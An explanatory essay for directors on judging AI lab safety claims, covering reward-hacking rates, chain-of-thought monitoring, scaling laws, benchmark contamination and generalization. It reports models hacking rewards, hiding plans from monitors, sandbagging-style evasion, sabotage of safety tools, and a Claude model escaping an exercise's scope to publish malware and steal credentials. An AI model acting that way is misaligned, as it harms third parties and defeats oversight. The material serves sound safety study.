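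The denominator of a cheating rate matters to a director. Suppose the old model tried 2,000 tasks, passed the visible tests on 400 and cheated on 32 of those, a rate of 8%. The new model tries the same 2,000, passes on 1,600 and also cheats on 32, a rate of 2%. The rate fell because the model now solves far more problems honestly, which is an improvement. But it cheats as many times as before, and if those 32 tasks are the hardest ones, it cheats where people are least able to check the work.

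Something like this may be happening in practice. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable. The paper could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks.

Tasks with no honest solution, which the engineer asked about, avoid part of the problem. Researchers make them by changing the tests of an ordinary programming problem to contradict the instructions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used such tasks on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The researchers first trained versions of it on written rules or values, then gave them reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allowed cheating. The earlier training did not prevent the cheating. A director who hears that the company trained its model on a code of conduct should still ask what the reinforcement learning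 rewarded.

### Why graders should not see the chain of thought

The engineer worried that a falling rate might mean less detection rather than less cheating. The chain of thought often helps tell the two apart, because models often write down what they are about to do. In the calendar example, a model might write that the real rule is complicated and that it will just return the three expected values. The property that makes this useful is called monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone.

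Developers avoid penalising written plans to cheat during training, because the model may gradually learn to cheat without writing about it, and a monitor that reads its chain of thought would then find nothing. Suppose a task is too hard for the model, so an honest attempt fails and scores 0, while a hack scores 1. If the grader, the program that assigns rewards, subtracts 2 whenever the chain of thought contains a plan to cheat, a hack with a written plan scores −1. A hack without one still scores 1, more than the honest failure. Training favours the attempts that score best, which here are the hacks without a written plan.

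OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on September 29, 2026, follow from this. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that the guidelines tell developers to avoid rewarding hacks, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and keep automated graders from seeing the model's reasoning. A monitor may read that reasoning, as long as its verdicts don't affect the reward.

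Companies have broken this rule by accident. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* ("CoT" is chain of thought and "RL" is reinforcement learning) that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its tests found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic made a similar error. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that about 8% of chains of thought reached the reward function and that the fault affected three models before anyone noticed.

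OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence that its own mistake did little harm. The graders gave about the same scores whether or not they saw the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepted this evidence, which its author said removed about 80% of the extra worry the disclosure would otherwise have caused him. The remaining doubt concerns rare behaviour. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those, and the grader had marked it down each time, the model could have learned to leave such goals out of its reasoning without changing any of the averages. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something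 of this kind at perhaps 3%.

How likely it is depends on the total amount of reinforcement learning, since even a tiny fraction of a huge run can be a lot of training. OpenAI does not publish that total because it is commercially sensitive, but a director can ask for it in confidence. On this point, a board may be able to check a safety claim more fully than an outside expert can.

### A fall at OpenAI that can be read in two ways

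The Astra system card reports a drop similar to the one in line 2, with enough detail to weigh both explanations. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past use, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them in a simulation, and ran a monitor over the results. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without asking, and Astra 34 times, 53% fewer. The share of tasks flagged for less serious behaviour, including reward hacking, also fell, from 19.46% for Sol to 13.62% for Astra.

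The monitor relied on the chain of thought, though, and the same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers asked it to sabotage a task. Its reasoning also showed signs that it recognised a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor caught all of Sol's misbehaviour, it would have had to miss a little over half of Astra's to produce the reported misbehaviour rates.

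There is good evidence that at least part of the improvement is real. Some of OpenAI's tests count the model's actions, so misbehaviour is recorded even if the chain of thought looks clean. In one, OpenAI set the models very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the surrounding system, which was off limits. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. In another, which OpenAI built after it finished training Astra, a warning or an access restriction blocked the way to finishing a task. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. When OpenAI left out the simulated tasks in which either model showed signs of recognising a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

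Most of the evidence that Astra can hide its reasoning comes from tests that told it to, and OpenAI says the model still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. But *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, argues that some of the behaviours OpenAI counts as better alignment may be warning signs.

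On balance the fall looks real to me in direction and uncertain in size.

The conclusions depend mostly on the tests that count actions, and those tests cover a narrow set of situations. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own results. Six days after release, it added to the card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

Monitorability can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's earlier study found that reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not appear to reduce it meaningfully. Astra's monitorability later declined, so a director who remembered only the earlier finding would now be too relaxed. She can follow the trend because OpenAI has released part of its test suite and added results for several older models to their system cards.

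### Line 2: "reward hacking fell from 8% to 2%"

The second line reads: "Most of the new ability comes from reinforcement learning; reward hacking fell from 8% to 2%."

A director may infer from the first half that the staff compared the model before and after reinforcement learning and saw a large difference. The gains are probably largest where a program can check the work, as in coding and mathematics. She should also expect the model to keep improving between pretraining runs, so a safety test run before the latest round of reinforcement learning tested an earlier version of the model. This doesn't mean that pretraining contributed little, because the share credited to each stage depends on which is counted first. The gains also may not extend to work that no program can check, such as giving legal advice.

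From the second half she can infer that a particular method, applied to particular tasks, now finds cheating in a smaller share of the cases it counts. This doesn't show that the model cheats less often, that it would behave as well on harder tasks, or that the rate in real use is 2%. Internal use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways when staff began using it. Existing tests had not captured these failures, so the company paused access and built new tests from what it had seen.

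The question to ask is: "What is the hacking rate when you measure it by a method that training never used?"

The staff might answer with results from either of the engineer's checks, the tasks with no honest solution or the sample of unflagged attempts. They should give counts as well as percentages, for both the old model and the new. They might also say that the 2% came from a monitor whose verdicts were never used in the reward. That is a good answer if they can add that no grader saw the chain of thought, which is worth checking because OpenAI and Anthropic both found out only afterwards that some graders had seen it.

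If the only measure of cheating comes from the detector used in training, the staff do not yet know whether cheating has fallen. Until they measure it another way, the committee should plan its safeguards around the 8%.

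## What scaling does and does not predict

The third line of the example briefing is a forecast: "The next run, at ten times the compute, will be an incremental step." The scaling laws behind line 1 predict a larger run's loss fairly well, so a listener can easily trust this forecast just as much.

### Two formulas for the loss

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, training data and compute. Researchers get one by training many small models and fitting a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to predict the loss of a model too expensive to train more than once.

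The best-known early example comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when a developer chooses the model's size well and has enough data, the loss follows this formula:

loss = (K / compute)^0.05

K is a constant that depends on details such as how the software splits text into tokens. The relation held while compute varied by a factor of about a hundred million. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. That is a drop of about 11%, for example from 2.00 to 1.78. A hundred times the compute lowers the loss by about 21%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

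Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a different formula to more than 400 models:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because no model can predict every next word. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, and the team found that a developer with more compute should increase both by about the same factor, so ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. For DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. With ten times the compute it gives 1.86, a fall of just under 4%.

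Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11% according to one respected formula and by 4% according to another. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no floor, though they noted that the curve would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

The two teams also disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training data. For a tenfold increase in compute, the 2020 paper recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data. Developers followed the advice and built ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens each, including DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher using about the same compute, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier mistake partly to the 2020 experiments, which had trained every model on the same number of tokens and with the same learning-rate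 schedule (a plan for how large the adjustments should be at each stage). The 2020 formula fit its own data well, but it led developers to train the largest models of the day on too little text.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the newer formula from partly reconstructed data, disputed the confidence intervals around its numbers. There is also no agreed explanation of why loss follows such curves, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out. Staff who extend the curve to a new run rely mostly on the fact that it has held before.

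### Lower loss, uneven marks

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every collection of text that Hoffmann and colleagues used to compare them. Its average score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, was more than 7 points higher, at 67.5%. The subjects moved very differently:

| MMLU subject | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual physics | 49.4% | 67.2% |
| Anatomy | 56.3% | 70.4% |
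| Machine learning | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Econometrics | 43.0% | 38.6% |
| College mathematics | 37.0% | 32.0% |

Some of these subjects have only about 100 questions, so the two declines may be due to chance. But a director who saw only the two models' losses could not have predicted that physics would gain 18 points and machine learning none. Chinchilla had the lower loss on a collection of mathematics problems but did worse on the college mathematics exam.

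OpenAI's models are a larger example of the same point. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI and compute, writes in his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. By the 2020 formula, each step lowered the loss by 21%. GPT-2 had trouble staying on topic for a page, GPT-3 could pick up a simple task from a few examples in its instructions, and GPT-4 passed professional exams. Nobody could have predicted those differences from the 21% figure, which is the same for all three steps.

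### Ten times which compute?

Everything so far concerns pretraining. Companies now also scale the compute they use for reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while it answers (inference compute), and staff may call any of these "scaling".

Scaling up pretraining drove most of the progress up to GPT-4, but pretraining has grown much less since then. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, notes that OpenAI scaled pretraining up by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model.

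Reinforcement learning has curves of its own, but they have a different shape, because a pass rate cannot go above 100% and may level off well below that. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M / compute)^B)

R is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose R is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and M is 10,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour). The model passes 40% of the tasks at 10,000 hours, 56% at 100,000 hours and just under 60% at a million hours. The first tenfold increase in compute raises the pass rate by 16 points, and the second raises it by 3. The curve describes tasks like those in training, so the ceiling on other tasks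 could be higher or lower.

In practice, it is harder to establish whether there is a ceiling than the formula suggests. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line to its training runs. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points indefinitely. Both fitted the observed range well, so a company in the middle of the S can't tell from a good fit alone whether the next tenfold increase will add 16 points or 3. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* was similarly limited because most of its runs covered only the early part of the curve. Only its 20-million-parameter models gave enough data to locate a ceiling, and for those models, pretraining loss predicted its height. If that holds for large models, a better pretrained model would also gain more from the reinforcement learning that follows.

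Ord questions how much compute the gains require. He compared the charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. On a school mathematics competition used as a benchmark, raising o1's reinforcement-learning compute 100-fold raised its score from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in the compute it used for answering raised its score from about 20% to 80%. The gain from answering compute was about twice as large. He found roughly the same 20-to-80 climb from answering compute for several other models and benchmarks, though some level off earlier. He estimated that a company would need to raise reinforcement-learning compute 10,000-fold to get the same climb.

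He also used earlier estimates that 100 times more pretraining is worth about 1,000 times more answering compute. Put together, his rules of thumb give a rough exchange rate for "ten times the compute":

| Ten times more compute for | Rough gain on a reasoning benchmark | When the company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 45 points | Once |
| Reinforcement learning | 15 points | Once |
| Answering | 30 points | Every time someone uses the model |

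These figures apply only in the steep middle of a curve, and the pretraining figure is an estimate based on another estimate, so only the ranking is worth remembering.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still cheap at first, because companies started from almost nothing. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times as much raises the total training bill by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025 and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far off. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase to be worth the money, after which cheap scaling of this kind would end.

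OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its o1 chart, so Ord had to judge the scale by eye, and other companies keep such curves confidential. A director can ask to see the company's own curves with the numbers included. Ord's argument is also about adding compute while methods stay broadly similar. A better training method could raise the ceiling or reach it sooner.

A safety committee needs to consider answering compute separately, because a company or a customer with enough money can raise it after release without a new training run. A model that passes 20% of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test on a small compute budget might pass most of them with 100 times as much compute. Approving a model means approving it at the compute budgets people will actually use, so the test should cover those budgets.

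### Where the trends stand

Unlike scaling laws, the most widely used trend lines plot ability against time. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores on many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. On this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which placed the change in trend at April 2024, found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.

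The line has been a good forecast so far. Epoch AI fitted it to record-setting models up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Extended to September 3, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, it predicts 165.3 points, and Astra scored 166. For the start of 2027 it predicts 170, with a 90% range from 166 to 176.

But the index doesn't measure compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6. Some of the difference came from reinforcement learning and some from better methods and data, which Epoch AI groups as software progress and tries to separate from the effect of compute. A director who hears that ability has risen 14 points a year can't work out from that how much the next tenfold increase in compute will add, and shouldn't expect a new model to be weaker because it used less compute.

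A single score also hides differences between a model's skills. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 on the mathematics part of the index but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, uses a measure that is easier to picture, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. Using a larger set of tasks released in January, called Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. The horizon grows 17-fold in a year at the faster rate and 3.6-fold at the slower one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A year later the frontier would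 be at roughly 200 hours, or five working weeks, on the faster trend and 44 hours on the slower one.

METR has warned about these numbers from the start. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks. By February, METR reported that even the larger set was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed so many of the tasks that the set could hardly measure a stronger one. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. And METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its chart, describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with those tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview came out at "at least 16 hours", so it reached the end of the ruler. (METR's June measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is disputed, belongs with the question of sudden jumps.)

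METR responded to this problem in November with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Progress on some abilities still looked exponential, but work that needs judgment lagged. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

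### Will the trend hold?

People who expect progress to slow point to the gap between benchmarks and work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, Ramez Naam compared the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He found that the length of task OpenAI's models could handle in real internal work at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart would predict, and that the gap was widening. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program must be able to mark them. Hong (2026) of Epoch AI supports his view in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* She gave six models real tasks from the institute's own work, and none met its standard for employees, including the two at the top of its index.

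The opposite case rests mainly on what AI now contributes to AI research. METR investigated Anthropic with unusual access and reported in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). It tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes these findings and argues that little stands in the way of further acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors. The public cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks redacted and the acceleration is hard to see without counting the company's unreleased models. Anthropic's directors can ask to read the redacted part.

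Ord's prediction is harder to judge. More than a year after his essay, the index was still on its trend line. This could mean that reinforcement learning could still produce more gains than he thought, or that companies sustained the progress by using longer answers, as he said they would have to. Public data isn't enough to tell which.

The evidence on real work and on benchmarks conflicts less than the papers' titles suggest. Progress has been fast where a program can check the result and slower where someone has to judge it. Revenue depends largely on messy work that is hard to check automatically, so Naam's and Hong's findings are a good reason to discount an optimistic sales forecast. Breaking into a computer network is a checkable task, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't, and models can practise it in simulation. A committee planning for security would therefore do better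 to assume that the steep trend continues.

### Line 3: "an incremental step"

The staff chose the tenfold increase themselves, and a scaling law lets them forecast the resulting loss. "Incremental step" is a fair description of that forecast, since a fall of 4% or 11% is small and the curve is smooth. But the line doesn't mention loss, so a director will read it as a description of what the model will be able to do. Neither formula includes a measure of that ability.

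The director can infer from the scaling curve that the next run will be expensive and that the staff expect the trend to continue. The curve doesn't show whether the new model's skill at hacking or biology will be close to the old one's. She also doesn't know yet which kind of compute will grow tenfold.

The staff may turn out to be right. GPT-4.5 scaled up pretraining about tenfold from GPT-4, and OpenAI soon dropped it. But it scored 11 points higher than the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. That gain is more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, though two years of better methods also contributed to it. Whether 11 points is "incremental" depends on what the extra ability lets people do.

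A director can make this explicit by asking, "Which compute would increase tenfold, and what result on which test would make you stop calling it incremental?"

Staff who have thought about it might say that they will spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning, which will triple the total bill, and that they expect a score between 40% and 55% on a biology test where the current model gets 35%. They might add that if the score exceeded 60%, they would tighten security before training any further. As with line 1, the loss curve does not answer the question. If staff say that nobody can forecast the biology score, they may well be right, but in that case they should remove the word "incremental" from the slide.

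Someone with research experience would ask more about the curve itself. She would ask how far beyond the largest test run the new one lies, because Hoffmann and colleagues found that their own line bent slightly, which made projections from very small models differ from those based on larger ones. She would also ask what else will change, since a company that spends ten times as much usually also changes the data, the model's design and the training schedule, and a training schedule caused the error in the 2020 formula. A fluent director can learn to ask these questions, but she may not know whether, say, a fifty-fold extrapolation is routine or reckless for this kind of run.

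Experience helps much less in forecasting a model's abilities. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A committee without a trustworthy forecast can still approve a training run on condition that staff write down beforehand which test result would stop the run, and test several checkpoints along the way.

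## How far trained behaviour generalizes

A committee that cannot forecast what a training run will produce has to rely on testing the result, and tests cover only some of the cases a model will meet. This limit gets little attention in line 4 of the example briefing, which reads, "The model passed 99.5% of 2,000 alignment tests, so we expect the same in deployment." That expectation depends heavily on generalization, which is how well what a model learned in training carries over to new cases.

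### Learning a rule or remembering the answers

Suppose a developer trains a small model on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to three digits, then asks it for 417 + 238. The model answers 655. If that sum was in the training data, the answer doesn't show that the model can add, because it may have memorized the sum, meaning stored it in a form it can reproduce. Memorization is useful for facts such as capital cities, but memorizing one sum doesn't help with others. So the developer also asks for 562 + 319, which she kept out of the training data. If the model answers 881, it has probably learned something about addition.

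She still doesn't know how much the model has learned, because both of her questions belong to its training distribution. This is the range of cases from which the training examples come, including how often each kind occurs, and here it consists of sums with up to three digits. A model that has learned to add three columns may get an eight-digit sum wrong. A difference between the cases a model trained on and the cases it is later given is called distribution shift.

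*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which two language models answered every question correctly on tasks like those in training. When the researchers changed the number of reasoning steps a task needed, the share of exactly correct answers fell to 0% in nearly every case. The tasks were artificial and the models are no longer new, so this is poor evidence of how often today's best models fail in the same way. But it does show that a model can score perfectly on familiar cases and 0% on cases that look quite similar.

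Most of the shifts a board should expect are mundane. Staff might test a model on ten-minute tasks in English, and customers in Brazil might then leave it running overnight or use it in Portuguese. The mix of tasks can also change even if the tasks themselves don't, as when a model that mainly wrote marketing copy becomes popular with accountants.

### A coding benchmark that leaked

Holding back a test question only works if the question stays out of the training data. Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions or answers end up there.

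SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that companies began using in August 2024 to compare models. Each problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 public software projects. The model reads the report and the unfixed code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests it cannot see. People had already fixed all of these bugs, and their fixes are on the public web.

In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working repairs.

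That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, where such flaws are presumably rarer because o3 could solve them. If all 82 were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models seemed to have prior knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, its chain of thought included a detail that the hidden tests required and that appeared in the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, with up to 15 turns for each. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem text. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's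 ID.

The audit did not establish how many points memorization had added to any model's score. Flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so a director who heard that the record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months could not have known how much the models had improved at programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which it found less contamination, though still some.

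### Do models generalize worse than people?

Companies can also train for a benchmark without putting any of its questions in the training data. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks this helps to explain why models that pass very hard tests still make silly mistakes in ordinary work. He told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, that developers have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and they take inspiration from the tests they want to do well on.

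Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but even more so, and "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to CTech's account of the interview, he also said that people need far fewer examples than models and are more robust, even in areas such as coding.

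Some experiments support him. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) gave people and models a game in which they chose their own goals and combined ingredients to reach them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during practice, but most models scored lower than people when tested on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people consistently used the relation between active and passive sentences, while models consistently did worse on the passive ones.

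But people also did badly on the unfamiliar tasks in this game. Their average score fell from 0.64 on the familiar tasks to 0.15, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to that. All these models are also at least a year old. GPT-6 Astra has since helped to prove a new result on prime numbers, which is hard to attribute to training for a test.

Comparing people and models by the number of examples they need may also overstate how well people generalize. A student who learns to program in 100 hours brings years of schooling and a brain shaped by evolution, and Sutskever himself allowed that evolution may have an edge over pretraining. Patel also raised the practical objection that a company could keep widening the range of its training tasks until few of its customers' requests fall outside it. Poor generalization would then make training expensive without severely limiting what the model can do.

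Sutskever's case is strong on how much practice a model needs, but weaker on how good the model eventually becomes. A safety committee mostly needs to know how good the model becomes, because a model that can break into networks is just as dangerous even if it needed a billion examples to learn how.

### Skill can travel without restraint

So far the question has been whether a model's skills carry over to a new setting. A director also has to ask whether the model will still behave there as its developers intended, and good results on skill are no evidence that it will.

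Anthropic's assessment of the four break-ins by its Claude models describes a case in which a model's skill carried over but its restraint did not. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a security exercise. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. It found a free email provider, opened an account at PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

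Throughout the episode, the model wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic at first accepted the model's statements about its beliefs, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on those statements alone.

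A model can also describe an action as wrong and still take it. Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical, then rationalized doing it in a simulated business. A test of its stated opinions alone would have missed this.

A plausible reason for the difference is that working in a new setting forces a model to make up for a lack of skill but not for a lack of restraint. If a login fails, the model has to try something else, but an attack on the wrong company's server may succeed.

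Anthropic then built a replica of the exercise in which the only solution required going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Before release, nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so Anthropic's audit did not reveal misconduct this severe. The company calls building alignment tests that represent real use an open research problem.

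### Bad conduct can spread

Training can also produce misconduct in settings it didn't cover. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security holes. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. A version they trained on secure code did not do this. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

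The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance. The 6% is the fairer figure, and it is still high for a model whose extra training consisted only of bad code.

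Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each of the eight resulting models misbehaved beyond the field it was trained on. When a user asked the model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it listed robbing a bank first.

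The team got the same result with reinforcement learning. A score gives a model far less information than thousands of worked examples do, so they suspected that training was strengthening something the model already contained. Inside GPT-4o they found patterns of activity that corresponded to unpleasant characters. Strengthening one of these, the "toxic persona" pattern, made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour in the retrained models. Further training on about 200 harmless examples also removed the misbehaviour.

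Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common the effect is. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 downloadable models they tested showed it in both training runs. Those two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, have more than 200 billion parameters. The misconduct tended to appear late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, training could be stopped after the model had learned at least 90% of the task but before the misconduct appeared.

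They conclude that careful developers can avoid the problem. That is reassuring for a hospital or bank that adapts a model with a few thousand examples, but less so for a frontier AI company, because the effect grew with model size and such a company keeps training to make its models more skilled. The fixes can also be incomplete. According to the studies collected in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), three methods that companies use reduced the misconduct, but particular prompts could still bring some of it out.

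Researchers disagree about why emergent misalignment happens. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) support the persona explanation in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents for text that matched the patterns behind the misconduct and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the idea of a model turning into a villain is a distraction. Before any harmful training, they measured how far 822 ordinary prompts lay from the harmful examples in the model's internal representation. After the training, the closer prompts tended to draw worse answers. The average correlation between distance and misconduct was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Rewriting harmful advice as code without changing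 its content also reduced the misconduct by about half on average, whereas format would presumably not matter if the model had simply turned into a villain.

Their figure is probably somewhat too high, since it comes from whichever layer of each model gave the best correlation. The AI model that scored the answers also agreed only moderately with human scorers. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment spread unevenly, in a pattern partly predictable from the model's state before the harmful training. If that holds for frontier models, staff who find bad examples in their training data can at least work out where to look first for the damage.

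### From cheating to sabotage

No company would release a model it had deliberately trained to write insecure code. Reward hacking is a more realistic problem because it arises in ordinary training. In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on what it can lead to. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about ways to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments.

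The model learned to cheat, as expected. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to. Prompts that strictly forbade hacking made the sabotage and lying more likely. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating against orders learns to disobey as well as to cheat.

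Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a narrower effect. When they trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it deceived and sabotaged oversight more, but it did not become broadly malicious.

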